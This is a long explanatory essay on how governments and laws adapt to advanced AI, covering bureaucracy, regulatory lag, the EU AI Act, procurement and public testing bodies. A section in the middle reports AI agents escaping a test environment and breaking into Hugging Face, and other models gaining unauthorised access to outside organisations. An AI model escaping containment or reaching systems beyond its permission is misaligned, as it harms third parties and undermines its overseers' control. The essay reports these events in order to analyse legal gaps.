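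Nick Caputo, who studies AI and law at Johns Hopkins University, denies that such bargains could replace shared rules. He expects bureaucracy to survive powerful AI and perhaps grow with it. He sees bureaucracy as how a large society takes in information, reasons about it, and makes and records decisions, and he thinks AI could help with all of this. He also hopes AI could make official decisions easier for outsiders to examine.

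Broughel agrees with Caputo about the bargaining but doubts that a more capable government would be a better one. He thinks the main problem is officials' incentives, not how much information they can process. Public comments on new rules are an example. Almost all of the 52 government offices in one survey said comments had led to at least some substantive changes. A detailed technical comment used to take money and expertise, so officials could infer that the sender had something at stake and probably knew something useful. Now anyone can produce one in minutes with AI. If officials can't tell the experts' comments from the rest, they may start to discount them all, and the experts will stop writing.

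Broughel also thinks that officials often make their real decisions before the formal process begins. Suppose a transport department has already decided to build a road the minister promised at the last election. AI could write a 400-page analysis supporting the road, but it could have written an equally polished one against it. The analysis would make the department look more thorough without changing its decision.

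In a published reply, Caputo accepts that agencies might use AI for show. But he thinks Congress, courts and the public could use it to check the agencies' work, which would give officials a reason to do better. Local residents could ask their own AI to look for errors in the 400 pages. They would probably find a false traffic forecast, but not the minister's promise if nobody had written it down. Finding errors would also achieve little unless a court or legislature could stop the road. Caputo grants that better oversight will probably need legal reforms as well as better AI, which brings him much closer to Broughel.

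In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi reject the idea that AGI will lead to a "truly post-human bureaucracy". They compare language models to markets and bureaucracies, which also organise relationships among people. They expect the result to be messy because both the technology and the institutions are imperfect.

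Their account of the technology already understates what it can do. They describe language models as producing text that loosely approximates human reasoning, but within months of their essay AI had solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics. But their doubts about bureaucracy don't depend on that description. People don't agree on what a welfare office should do the way mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof, and greater intelligence won't necessarily settle the disagreement.

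Farrell and Shalizi think that people who expect AGI to fix government often see bureaucracy as a machine for carrying out the leader's orders, and disobedient staff as its main fault. They believe this view helped inspire the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's project to cut the federal bureaucracy, though they accept that the cuts had many other causes. DOGE tried to use AI for many open-ended tasks, often with bad results.

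In Programmable Mutter's *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, Farrell contrasts this with reformers who want to give officials more freedom to respond to the public. Both groups want a more capable government, but they disagree about whom it should answer to. A minister could use software that reads every benefit claim to find caseworkers who are too generous, or a caseworker could use it to find families who haven't claimed money they are owed. Schneier on Security's *AI in Government* describes DOGE's use of AI as mostly a way to consolidate power, but argues that a different administration could use the same technology to benefit the public.

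## Why does law change more slowly than AI?

Legislators could stop a minister from using AI to identify generous caseworkers, but a new law usually takes years to draft, pass and enforce. Scholars offered explanations for such delays long before modern AI, and they disagree about the cause.

In 1922, the sociologist William Ogburn coined the term "cultural lag" for the time that habits, beliefs and institutions take to adjust to new machines. His classic example was the car, which became fast and common before towns had suitable roads for it. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a different problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can easily change it, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, they depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. A 2011 book by Gary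 Marchant and his co-authors examined the "pacing problem", in which legislatures, agencies and courts work too slowly to keep rules up to date with technology.

Suppose a company starts delivering parcels by drone over a small town. Cultural lag would be the years in which residents, insurers and the police still expect parcels to come by van. The council would face the Collingridge dilemma if it didn't know at first whether noise, crashes or spying would be the main problem, and by the time it found out, the town's shops had sold their vans and depended on drones. The pacing problem can arise even if the council knows what it wants. A ban on night flights might need a consultation, two votes and an appeal, and by the time it takes effect, the company may have switched to machines the ban doesn't cover. Faster procedures would reduce this delay, but they wouldn't help if the council didn't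 yet know what to ban.

Saying that law "lags" also implies that it should have changed sooner. The sociologist C. Wright Mills complained in 1959 that talk of cultural lag disguises opinions about which changes ought to have happened as statements about timing. A resident who likes getting parcels at midnight wouldn't call a ban on midnight deliveries overdue. Measuring how long a rule takes is much easier than showing that it should have come sooner.

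### From a problem to an enforced rule

Before lawmakers can address a problem, somebody has to notice it. In a factory, that may be an injured worker or an inspector, but when an advanced AI model misbehaves, the company that trained it is often the first to find out. Officials or legislators then have to draft a rule that covers the harm without also covering unrelated businesses, and the legislature has to pass it. Many laws leave the details to an agency, which publishes a proposal, collects comments and issues a final version. Companies that dislike the result can sue, and a court may suspend the rule while it decides. Finally, officials have to find and penalise people who break the rule, often after a grace period.

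These stages mostly happen one after another, so the delays add up. Suppose it takes one year to notice the problem, one to draft a rule, two to pass it, two for agency rulemaking, one for litigation and one for the grace period. Officials would then start enforcing the rule eight years after the problem began. An AI that drafted the rule in an afternoon would only shorten the delay to seven years. AI companies can do more of their work in parallel, training the next model while customers are still getting used to the last one.

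*Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued between 1981 and 2010. They took more than seven years on average, ranging from 15 months to 19 years. OSHA issued 47 new safety rules in the 1980s and 1990s but only 11 between then and 2012, according to Insurance Journal's *OSHA Hit for Taking Too Long to Adopt Workplace Safety Rules* (2012). It had been studying silica dust, which causes lung disease and cancer, since 1974 but didn't issue a new rule until 2016.

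Experts and officials told GAO that the required procedures had multiplied, that courts demanded a lot of evidence and that OSHA's priorities kept shifting. When OSHA concentrated on one standard, work on several others suffered. Some experts also thought that OSHA, after losing in court, had started trying to make every standard lawsuit-proof. Officials denied this, saying they expected lawsuits "no matter what", according to EHS Today's *GAO Chief*. In some cases, GAO couldn't tell why a standard had taken so long.

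An agency that skips the slow steps of rulemaking can end up with no rule. OSHA can issue emergency standards, but Occupational Health & Safety's *GAO Says OSHA Takes Too Long to Develop Safety Standards* (2012) reported that it hadn't done so since 1983 because it found the legal requirements for evidence so hard to meet. OSHA used the power again during the pandemic, and in November 2021 it required large employers to have their staff vaccinated or tested for COVID-19. The Supreme Court blocked that rule about ten weeks later.

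### Is rulemaking slow in general?

OSHA may be unusual. Legal scholars use the term "ossification" for the idea that procedural requirements have made it slow and difficult for American agencies to issue rules. Yackee and Yackee (2010), in *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, tested this idea with data on every active federal rule-writing agency from 1983 to 2006. They found that agencies issued plenty of rules fairly quickly. Procedural requirements seemed to speed rules up, though this effect may fade or reverse as a proposal gets older. Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, looked at 1950 to 1990 and found only weak evidence of a serious or widespread problem.

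Some earlier research pointed the same way. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) describes a study that looked at 150 environmental rules and found barely any link between how long a rule took and White House review, which critics often blame for delays.

Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that nothing in the Yackees' 2012 study contradicts the ossification thesis, and criticised its methods, data and choice of years. He also pointed out that many experts on particular agencies consider slow rulemaking a serious problem. Their opinion deserves some weight, but people who spend a decade on one stalled rule may not notice the many others that were completed.

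Average times can hide the slow rules that people complain about. If an agency issues 95 routine rules that take a year each and five difficult ones that take eight years each, the average is only about 16 months. The average also leaves out rules that an agency abandons. A study that measures from the date an agency publishes a proposal would have missed nearly forty years of work on silica before the proposal. The Cato Institute's *Embracing Ossification* recounts a related claim by the law professor Thomas McGarity that agencies had begun to set policy by other means because formal rules had become so hard to issue.

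The Yackees give good reason to doubt that the American government is slow at everything. But the first safety rules for the most advanced AI would probably be among the five difficult ones, because they would be new, technically disputed and expensive for companies that can afford good lawyers.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021. The draft dealt mostly with particular uses of AI, such as software that ranks job applicants, and had no special rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, while the European Parliament and the member states were still working on the text, and they added rules for general-purpose models. The Act became law in 2024, and its provisions apply from different dates.

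| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| June 13, 2024 | Parliament and the member states adopt it |
| August 1, 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| February 2, 2025 | The first bans apply |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties begin for companies that provide general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission can investigate and fine those companies |
| December 2, 2026 | Two further bans apply |
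| December 2, 2027 | Duties begin for stand-alone high-risk systems (originally August 2, 2026) |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk systems built into products (originally August 2, 2027) |

The EU postponed the last two dates by amending the Act before they arrived. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* proposed the amendment on November 19, 2025, Parliament approved the final text the following June, and it took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. That was six days before the duties for stand-alone systems would have begun.

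Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the delay was partly meant to give companies the technical standards and guidelines they needed. Without them, a company selling software that ranks job applicants would have had to meet the law's accuracy requirement before anyone had settled how to measure accuracy. But job applicants will have to wait 16 months longer for the law's protection, until December 2027, more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed the law.

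The EU took about eight months to amend the Act, compared with more than three years to pass it. It can evidently legislate faster when a deadline is close and the changes are narrow. Along with a postponement, the amendment included bans on "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, and on using AI to create child sexual abuse material, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. Both bans took effect on December 2, 2026, little more than a year after the Commission proposed the amendment.

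Companies that provide general-purpose models also had obligations for a year before the Commission could investigate them, order changes or impose fines, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission can now fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, which would be €1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of €50 billion.

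### The break-in at Hugging Face

The Commission gained these powers just after an incident that tested the Act's limits. In July 2026, AI agents OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI announced five days later that its agents were responsible.

The EU AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development done before a company places a system on the market or puts it into service. According to *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, the exemption doesn't cover "testing in real-world conditions", and "putting into service" means first using a system for its intended purpose. OpenAI planned to run its test in isolation, not in real-world conditions, but its agents reached another company's computers. Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell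 It to Be Bound by It* that an internal research model OpenAI had never released played the largest confirmed part.

It is disputed whether the Act applies when an AI agent escapes from a test. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly doesn't apply to development and testing, and that its drafters "never envisaged" this. A Commission official replied, "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as this one did. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' reporting.

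Both readings of the Act leave a gap. If Scannell is right, the Act doesn't apply to a company's most powerful models while it is testing them, even if they have fewer safeguards than its public ones. If the Commission is right, a company can test a dangerous model behind weak barriers, and the Commission can't enforce the Act until something gets out and causes harm in Europe.

Some lawyers foresaw the problem before July, though Scannell may be right that legislators didn't. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) set out four ways to read the Act as covering models a company uses only internally, along with the objections to them. Andrš also argues that unreleased models may fall under the Act. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the Act required OpenAI to report this incident, but that companies might not have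 to report future ones.

OpenAI did inform the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The office decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to Euronews' reporting in *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026). An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes Google's report in September that a Gemini model had done much the same during a test. The requests are only questions, and as of mid-October the Commission had not announced that any company had broken the law.

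Newer American laws had a similar gap. California, New York and Illinois require developers of advanced AI to report "critical safety incidents", but Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, doubt that the break-in counts as one. Three of the four kinds of incident in these laws involve actual harm, such as bodily injury or more than a billion dollars of damage. The fourth requires that a model deceived its developer to get around controls, that it did so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and that the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents might meet any one of these conditions, but it is far from clear that they meet all of them.

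Arnold and Llerena object that officials often can't know whether an incident meets these conditions without the details a report is supposed to provide. This gap resembles Collingridge's problem, because legislators had to guess which incidents would turn out to be important. Slow procedure can't explain it, since California's governor had signed the state's law less than ten months before the break-in.

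### Congress and the United Nations

After the break-in, members of Congress proposed requiring developers to have a "kill switch", a way to suspend or shut down a model that poses a severe risk. Bills like this stalled in 2026. A bill normally has to get through a committee and a vote in each chamber and then get the president's signature. A bill with a 70% chance at each of these five steps has only a 17% chance of passing all of them. Most bills also need 60 of the Senate's 100 members to agree to end debate. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will have to start over in the next one.

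States can pass AI laws without waiting for Congress, but Congress can override them. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general wrote to oppose a proposed federal clause that would have done so, according to the California Attorney General (2025).

International agreement is even harder to reach. On November 21, 2026, governments at a United Nations arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. They had been discussing these weapons for 13 years. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that experts now have two years to draw up a text, but governments haven't decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

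The conference works by consensus, so one government can block a decision. If 100 governments each independently had a 99% chance of accepting a proposal, there would be about a 37% chance that all of them accepted it. Real governments bargain and copy one another, so this isn't an estimate for the Geneva talks. But the need for consensus helps explain why California could pass an AI law in a year, while the EU took three years and the UN took 13 to agree to start writing rules. Another explanation is that some governments don't want rules, and better procedures wouldn't change that.

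### Using the laws that already exist

Fraud, negligence and consumer-protection laws apply to a new technology from the day it appears, which is the best reply to the claim that law always lags. American states have been testing these laws on OpenAI.

Within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, 15 state attorneys general told the company to preserve all its evidence about the break-in. They wrote that it might have violated existing state and federal law, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). In October, the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. A nonprofit also sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the case completely without merit.

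California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, less than four months after the company's announcement. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta's two main claims are that OpenAI deceived people with its promises about safety and security, and that its conduct is a public nuisance, a very old legal idea that covers activities endangering a whole community. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the safeguards it has since added and the reports it has published.

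Florida had already sued OpenAI on June 1 over ChatGPT's risks to the public, with claims of deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability, fraud and public nuisance. It is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). If a court found 100,000 violations, the penalties could reach $1 billion without any law written for AI.

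Old laws can cover new problems because their wording is general. While OSHA spent years writing detailed standards, it could still use its general power to require employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards. A judge can rule on whether OpenAI deceived its customers without having a legal definition of an AI agent or determining whether the agent was on the market.

However, a law can apply immediately and still take years to have an effect. In 2000, Santa Clara County, California, began a public nuisance case against lead paint makers that ended in a $305 million settlement in 2019. At that pace, California's case against OpenAI would finish in 2045. Companies may change their behaviour much sooner to avoid being sued. OpenAI says it has already strengthened its safeguards, but it had other reasons to do so, so this is weak evidence that old laws are enough.

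Lawsuits also have gaps. A deception claim depends on what a company told people, so a company that promised nothing about safety would be harder to sue successfully. An order against OpenAI wouldn't bind its competitors, although it might make them more cautious. And courts mostly act after something has gone wrong. They can make a company pay for a hacked website, but a catastrophe could cost more than everything the company owns.

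### When waiting is better

Slow lawmaking also prevents some mistakes. If the EU had passed the Commission's 2021 draft within a few months, it would have had a law without rules for general-purpose models just before they became the most important kind of AI. It would then have needed to amend the law almost at once, while companies were still spending money to comply with the first version.

The value of waiting depends on how hard a rule is to undo. For example, a safety rule might cost companies $1 billion a year, with a 50% chance of preventing $3 billion of harm a year and a 50% chance of preventing none. After one year, everyone would know which is true, whether or not the rule was in force.

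If legislators pass the rule now and can't repeal it for ten years, the expected net benefit is $0.5 billion a year, or $5 billion in total. If they wait a year and pass it only if it works, they have a 50% chance of gaining $2 billion a year for the remaining nine years, for an expected total of $9 billion. If they can pass the rule now and repeal it after a year if it fails, that is the best option, because they also get the first year's expected $0.5 billion, for a total of $9.5 billion.

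Rules are often hard to undo, because companies build their products around them and those that have paid to comply may not want newcomers to avoid the cost. But technology can also become hard to undo. Collingridge wanted people to develop it in small steps, without waiting for all the facts, and to keep it flexible so that they could still correct mistakes once they understood them. A benefits agency would be following his advice if it moved one type of claim to AI at a time and kept its caseworkers until it knew the results.

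Faster AI progress makes delay more harmful. If AI did produce a century of technological progress in a decade, a rule that took seven years to write would arrive after seventy years' worth of change at the old pace. The calculation also assumes that a year of harm costs only money and that people can fix everything later. If AI helped someone start a pandemic in that year, legislators could not undo the harm, even if they then knew the rule would have worked.

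## Why do public agencies find it harder than companies to use and understand AI?

Even when a law passes on time, officials have to understand the technology to apply it, and many agencies also want to use AI in their own work. Most of the delay comes from specific causes, such as annual budgets, buying rules and pay scales, rather than the bureaucratic inertia that people often blame. Some of these constraints protect the public, while others only waste time.

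Suppose a private insurer and a public benefits agency both want software that reads doctors' reports. The insurer's manager can try three products, pay for the best one and cancel it a few months later. The agency has to request money in next year's budget, invite bids, get security approval for the winning product and connect it to a payment system from the 1980s. It must also be able to explain to a claimant why the software turned her down. If the product fails, the insurer loses some money, but the agency's director may have to explain the failure to a legislative committee.

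### Two years to sign a contract

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases at four American agencies: the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs, and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the rest of the government. The auditors read 44 contracts and agreements and also interviewed officials at the Department of Commerce. They didn't pick the purchases at random, so their findings show what can go wrong but not how often it does.

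Officials at all five agencies described the same six problems: too few technical experts, uncertain rights over data, slow contracting, vague requirements, difficulty testing AI and unpredictable prices. One problem often causes another. At Veterans Affairs, officials buying software to help with benefit claims struggled to set criteria for choosing a supplier because they had too few experts to ask.

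Senior leaders at Veterans Affairs told GAO that an ordinary contract can take two years to award, and that approvals alone can take up to a year. They said that at that pace, agencies are no longer buying innovation. An agency that started such a contract process in autumn 2024 would have signed the contract in autumn 2026, with requirements written for models two years out of date.

Agencies can save time by ordering through an existing contract, but then they have to accept its terms. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) did this to get AI that helps communities plan for disasters, and found that it couldn't require the supplier to keep testing the system after the sale. Another FEMA system assessed damage from aerial photographs, but FEMA hadn't obtained the right to share the results with other federal agencies or the states, which are the most likely to need them after a hurricane.

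Prices are also hard to predict. The Army rejected a proposal for AI targeting software for a new combat vehicle, with a licence priced at about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet. Officials on another Army project said buyers often budget for training a model but forget the computing it needs afterwards.

Agencies also repeat one another's mistakes. Veterans Affairs tried a tool that looked for signs of suicidal thoughts in veterans' survey answers, and dropped it in January 2023 because it wasn't enough of an improvement to justify the cost. Officials kept no record of what they had learned, although the department had several other AI projects on suicide prevention. FEMA staff noticed that their damage model did poorly at telling types of dwelling apart, but didn't record that either. None of the four agencies required staff to record such lessons.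 All four accepted GAO's recommendation to start doing so, which would cost very little.

Caution can still be sensible in a market that changes this quickly. A senior GSA official compared it to search engines in the early 2000s, when an agency might have committed to AltaVista just before Google took over. But that risk is a better argument for short contracts than for slow procurement, because an agency that takes two years to choose the wrong product is worse off than one that chooses it in a week and can leave after a month.

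### Which delays protect people?

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ended in 2019, shows what can happen when a government automates too quickly. It compared welfare claims with tax records and demanded money back from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing. Suppose someone earned $26,000 in six months of work, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the next six. The software spread the income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, so the person seemed to have earned $1,000 a fortnight while reporting no income.

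Robodebt used simple averaging, not AI, but a better model could make the same kind of mistake for reasons that are harder to find. Requiring the agency to prove each debt before demanding payment would have slowed the scheme, but it would also have protected people from false debts.

Other slow rules have a similar purpose. Competitive bidding makes it harder for a minister to give a contract to a friend. Privacy law may stop a tax office from searching medical records for signs of undeclared income, even if AI could do it in an afternoon. GSA's terms for USAi, its chatbot service for federal staff, limit suppliers' access to what officials type. But a rigid pay scale or a failure to record lessons protects nobody. Some rules can either protect people or just cause delay, depending on how agencies apply them. A security check on a new product may prevent a leak of veterans' records, but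 repeating the whole check at a second agency adds months of delay and little extra protection.

Officials' incentives can cause further delay. Suppose caseworkers wrongly refuse 200 claims a year, and new software would wrongly refuse only 50. The public would be better off with the software. But a journalist could trace those 50 refusals to the official who approved the software, while no single person caused the 200. An official who wants to keep their job may prefer to study the software for another year. A company has less of this problem if its managers share in the gains when a risk succeeds.

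In an essay for Americans for Responsible Innovation, Bullock warns that governments can adopt AI too slowly as well as too quickly. He would keep human approval for high-stakes decisions and require that people can audit automated ones. In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) call it "authoritarian efficiency" when a government can act but lacks legitimacy. They add that refusing to use a system that would clearly help people also fails the public.

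### How much AI do agencies use?

The number of AI uses at American federal agencies more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, according to figures from the government's chief information officer that GAO cites. This growth can't be compared directly with the share of American companies that use AI, about a quarter, because it counts uses rather than organizations. If officials counted agencies the way the Census Bureau counts companies, every department GAO studied would be a user. The Defense Department alone has a classified list of more than 200 AI-related activities.

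The number of organizations that use AI is a poor measure of how much work AI does. A department of 100,000 people in which 500 use a chatbot counts as an adopter, and so does a ten-person design studio in which everyone uses one all day. GSA chose to pay for USAi by usage because it didn't expect most employees to use it extensively. By February 2026, agencies had also retired at least three of the 13 systems GAO examined, one of them before it went into regular use. Companies abandon plenty of AI projects too, so these cases don't prove that agencies are worse at using AI. The figures support only the conclusion that American agencies have started to use AI widely but often not deeply.

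### What companies know and officials don't

Information asymmetry, where one side knows more than the other, is a serious problem for anyone who has to regulate AI. Companies know which models they plan to train next, what their unreleased models can do and how often those models misbehave. Officials mostly know what companies have published, told them or let them test.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, says that competition leads AI companies to keep much of what they know secret, and that policymakers' briefings are infrequent and tend to be "high-level and sanitized". It cites the 2026 releases of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which were much better than earlier models at carrying out large cyberattacks. Experts had warned for over a year that such models were coming, but the White House set up a task force only after they were released, and the Treasury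 and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to a hurried meeting. Weeks later, the agency that defends America's critical infrastructure against hackers still didn't have access to Mythos.

Officials can inspect most other products more easily than AI models. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) compares AI with cars, which government researchers crash into walls with dummies inside before publishing the results. They can do that because anyone can buy a car. An unreleased model exists only on its developer's computers, so nobody else can test it without the developer's permission or a legal order.

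A government team that has permission to test a model may still lack the time or money to find what the company has found. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 attempts, on average. If the government team can afford only 100 attempts, it has about a 10% chance of seeing the behaviour, so it will probably report, truthfully, that the model passed every test. A company that runs 10,000 attempts is almost certain to see the behaviour.

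Agencies can also be unsure what to test. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI don't exist, because the systems vary so much. Engin and colleagues argue that a regulator can order a company to be transparent without being able to tell whether it has complied. For example, a company could hand over a million lines of test logs to an agency with two engineers, who would have little idea which lines mattered.

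### The public testing bodies

The main American body for testing advanced AI is NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until this year. Congress's statement on the 2026 budget gives it "up to $10,000,000", as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*. NIST's *Budget updates and discussion* (2026) puts the figure at $11 million. The Institute for Progress counts about $15 million, including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. At its October revenue rate, Anthropic takes in $10 million about every 65 minutes.

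Britain's AI Security Institute has much more money than the American centre. ABC News says the centre gets about an eighth of the British institute's budget, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the institute has almost six times the centre's funding and more than three times its staff. ABC News puts the American budget at $10 million and Transformer puts it at $15 million, so both ratios imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year. The Institute for Progress calculates that the centre would get $850 million if the United States spent the same share of its government budget on testing as Britain does.

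*Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) compares the centre's budget with the $2.1 billion that the Food and Drug Administration spends overseeing drugs. The drug regulator has far more products to check, so AI testing may need far less money. The bigger difference is that a drug company must prove its product works before selling it, while an AI company can decline to join the American tests.

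NIST's *Careers at CAISI* confirms that companies work with the American centre voluntarily. Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* reports that in May 2026 the centre announced agreements to test the three companies' models before release. The British institute has no direct regulatory powers either, but it seems to get more out of its access. According to Transformer, the safety documentation that Anthropic published for Mythos and Fable, and that OpenAI published for GPT-5.6, lists several weaknesses found by the British testers and none found by the Americans. The American centre may have found some that the companies didn't publish.

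The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal position of the three. Under the AI Act, the Commission can require documents from a company and, if these aren't enough, demand access to the model, including its source code. These powers are only a few months old, and they may not cover models that a company is still testing. Even with legal access, the Office needs engineers who can make sense of what a company hands over.

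Hiring those engineers is hard on a government salary. The ordinary American federal pay scale topped out at $195,200 in Washington in 2025. The Institute for Progress puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000, including benefits and overheads, so $10 million would pay for 28 people but no computers to run tests on. NIST can use special rules to pay senior researchers more, but it can't match the value of company shares. Kornbluh writes that Anthropic's stock-market listing left hundreds of its employees worth more than $100 million each.

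Some excellent people take the jobs anyway. In July, Transformer identified Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning its models, as the centre's head of AI safety. By the end of November, Kornbluh described him as a member of OpenAI's board. The move may have had nothing to do with pay, but losing even one person makes a noticeable difference to a small team.

Federal hiring rules make it difficult to recruit technical staff quickly, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*. At the end of September 2026, NIST's careers page listed six teams at the centre, none of them hiring. NIST, the centre's parent body, had already lost about 420 employees by May 2025, by its own count.

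More money is coming, but annual budgets delay it. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) describes a White House request to raise the centre's budget to $27 million for 2027 and fund 34 new posts for AI work at NIST. Officials prepared the request before the release of Mythos and GPT-5.5, the models that caused the alarm, so it doesn't account for them. In November, more than a month into the 2027 budget year, ABC News was still reporting a budget of $10 million. A company that had underestimated its computing needs in April could have signed a new contract by May.

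Even sympathetic legislators have trouble speeding this up. Representative Jay Obernolte told FedScoop that the centre probably needs close to $100 million a year, and the Institute for Progress estimates $84 million. But when House members tried to add more money to a bill on the centre, Transformer reports, a procedural rule held them to a $20 million ceiling set by another committee. The rule stops supporters of one programme from spending money that the budget doesn't have, but it can also block an increase that nearly everyone involved agrees is needed.

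Other officials don't have to use what the centre learns. It seems to have tested Mythos or Fable days before the government restricted foreign access to them, but Transformer found that its results had little influence on that decision. In June, the administration also stopped it from publishing its assessments of models. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the Office of Senator Ted Budd, called on June 30 for publication to resume, but by November the centre still wasn't publishing. It may be sensible to keep detailed instructions for a cyberattack secret, but keeping everything secret leaves Congress, the states and smaller countries as dependent on the companies' own accounts as they were before the centre existed.

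### Agencies that moved quickly

Parts of the American government have bought AI in much less than the two years that Veterans Affairs described. GSA launched a programme for government-wide technology deals in April 2025 and had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google by August. Because GSA negotiated for all agencies, a small agency no longer had to bargain alone with a company that might be worth more than a hundred times its annual budget. In July 2025, the Defense Department signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies. These agreements were of a special type that is mostly exempt from the normal buying rules.

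The Defense Department first funded its Maven programme without clear written requirements so that it could get the technology as soon as possible. Officials then found that they couldn't hold suppliers to their weekly deliverables, because the contracts didn't specify precisely what the suppliers owed. They have since added performance requirements. Other agencies could copy some of Maven's methods without giving up any safeguards. Maven gave small contracts to several suppliers and tested their products before committing to larger ones, and it worked in 90-day stages, so officials could discover a bad choice within months.

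GAO has found that agreements outside the normal rules can reduce accountability and transparency. The Defense Department also had advantages that a benefits agency lacks, including a huge budget and leaders who treated delay as a danger in itself. Officials who are slow to approve a weapon may be warned that China will get there first, but usually no one complains when a pension tool is approved slowly.

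Estonia moved quickly without lowering its safeguards. It rebuilt its administration after regaining independence in 1991, so it had fewer old systems to replace. Since the early 2000s, its agencies have exchanged records through a shared network, and citizens have used a digital identity card to sign documents and deal with the state. An agency generally shouldn't ask people for information that another agency already holds. For many of their records, people can check online which officials have looked at them, so snooping is easier to catch than in a country that keeps its files on paper.

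Most of this is ordinary software, so it doesn't prove that Estonia will be good at using AI. But a model that helps with benefit claims needs reliable records, a secure way to reach them and a log of who used them, and Estonia already has these. A larger country would find this harder to set up, since Estonia has only about 1.3 million people and didn't have to connect thousands of local systems built over half a century.

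## Do governments lag because they cannot act or because they choose not to?

Slow budgeting and small staffs hold back governments that want to act on AI, but some governments may not want to, and faster hiring would not change that. On September 12, 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI called for more government oversight. Two days later, President Trump dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy", according to the Associated Press's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

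The US executive branch can evidently act on AI within weeks when it wants to. In 2026 it barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's latest models, and three leading labs paused their cryptography research at the NSA's request.

Congress seems less able to act. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards. Companies had little reason to oppose that, yet the Associated Press found little follow-up. Senator Rick Scott, a Republican, doubted that Congress would manage AI when it struggles to pass a budget. The House AI task force's report was less than two years old when House Speaker Mike Johnson said new technology had made it obsolete, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

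### What the White House has said it wants

The administration's July 2025 action plan, *Winning the Race*, described American dominance in AI as a national security imperative. A later proposal would create no new regulators and would override state AI laws, according to AGORA's summary, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president has praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. During a visit to China, Trump said the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology, according to Kornbluh, who favours much stricter rules.

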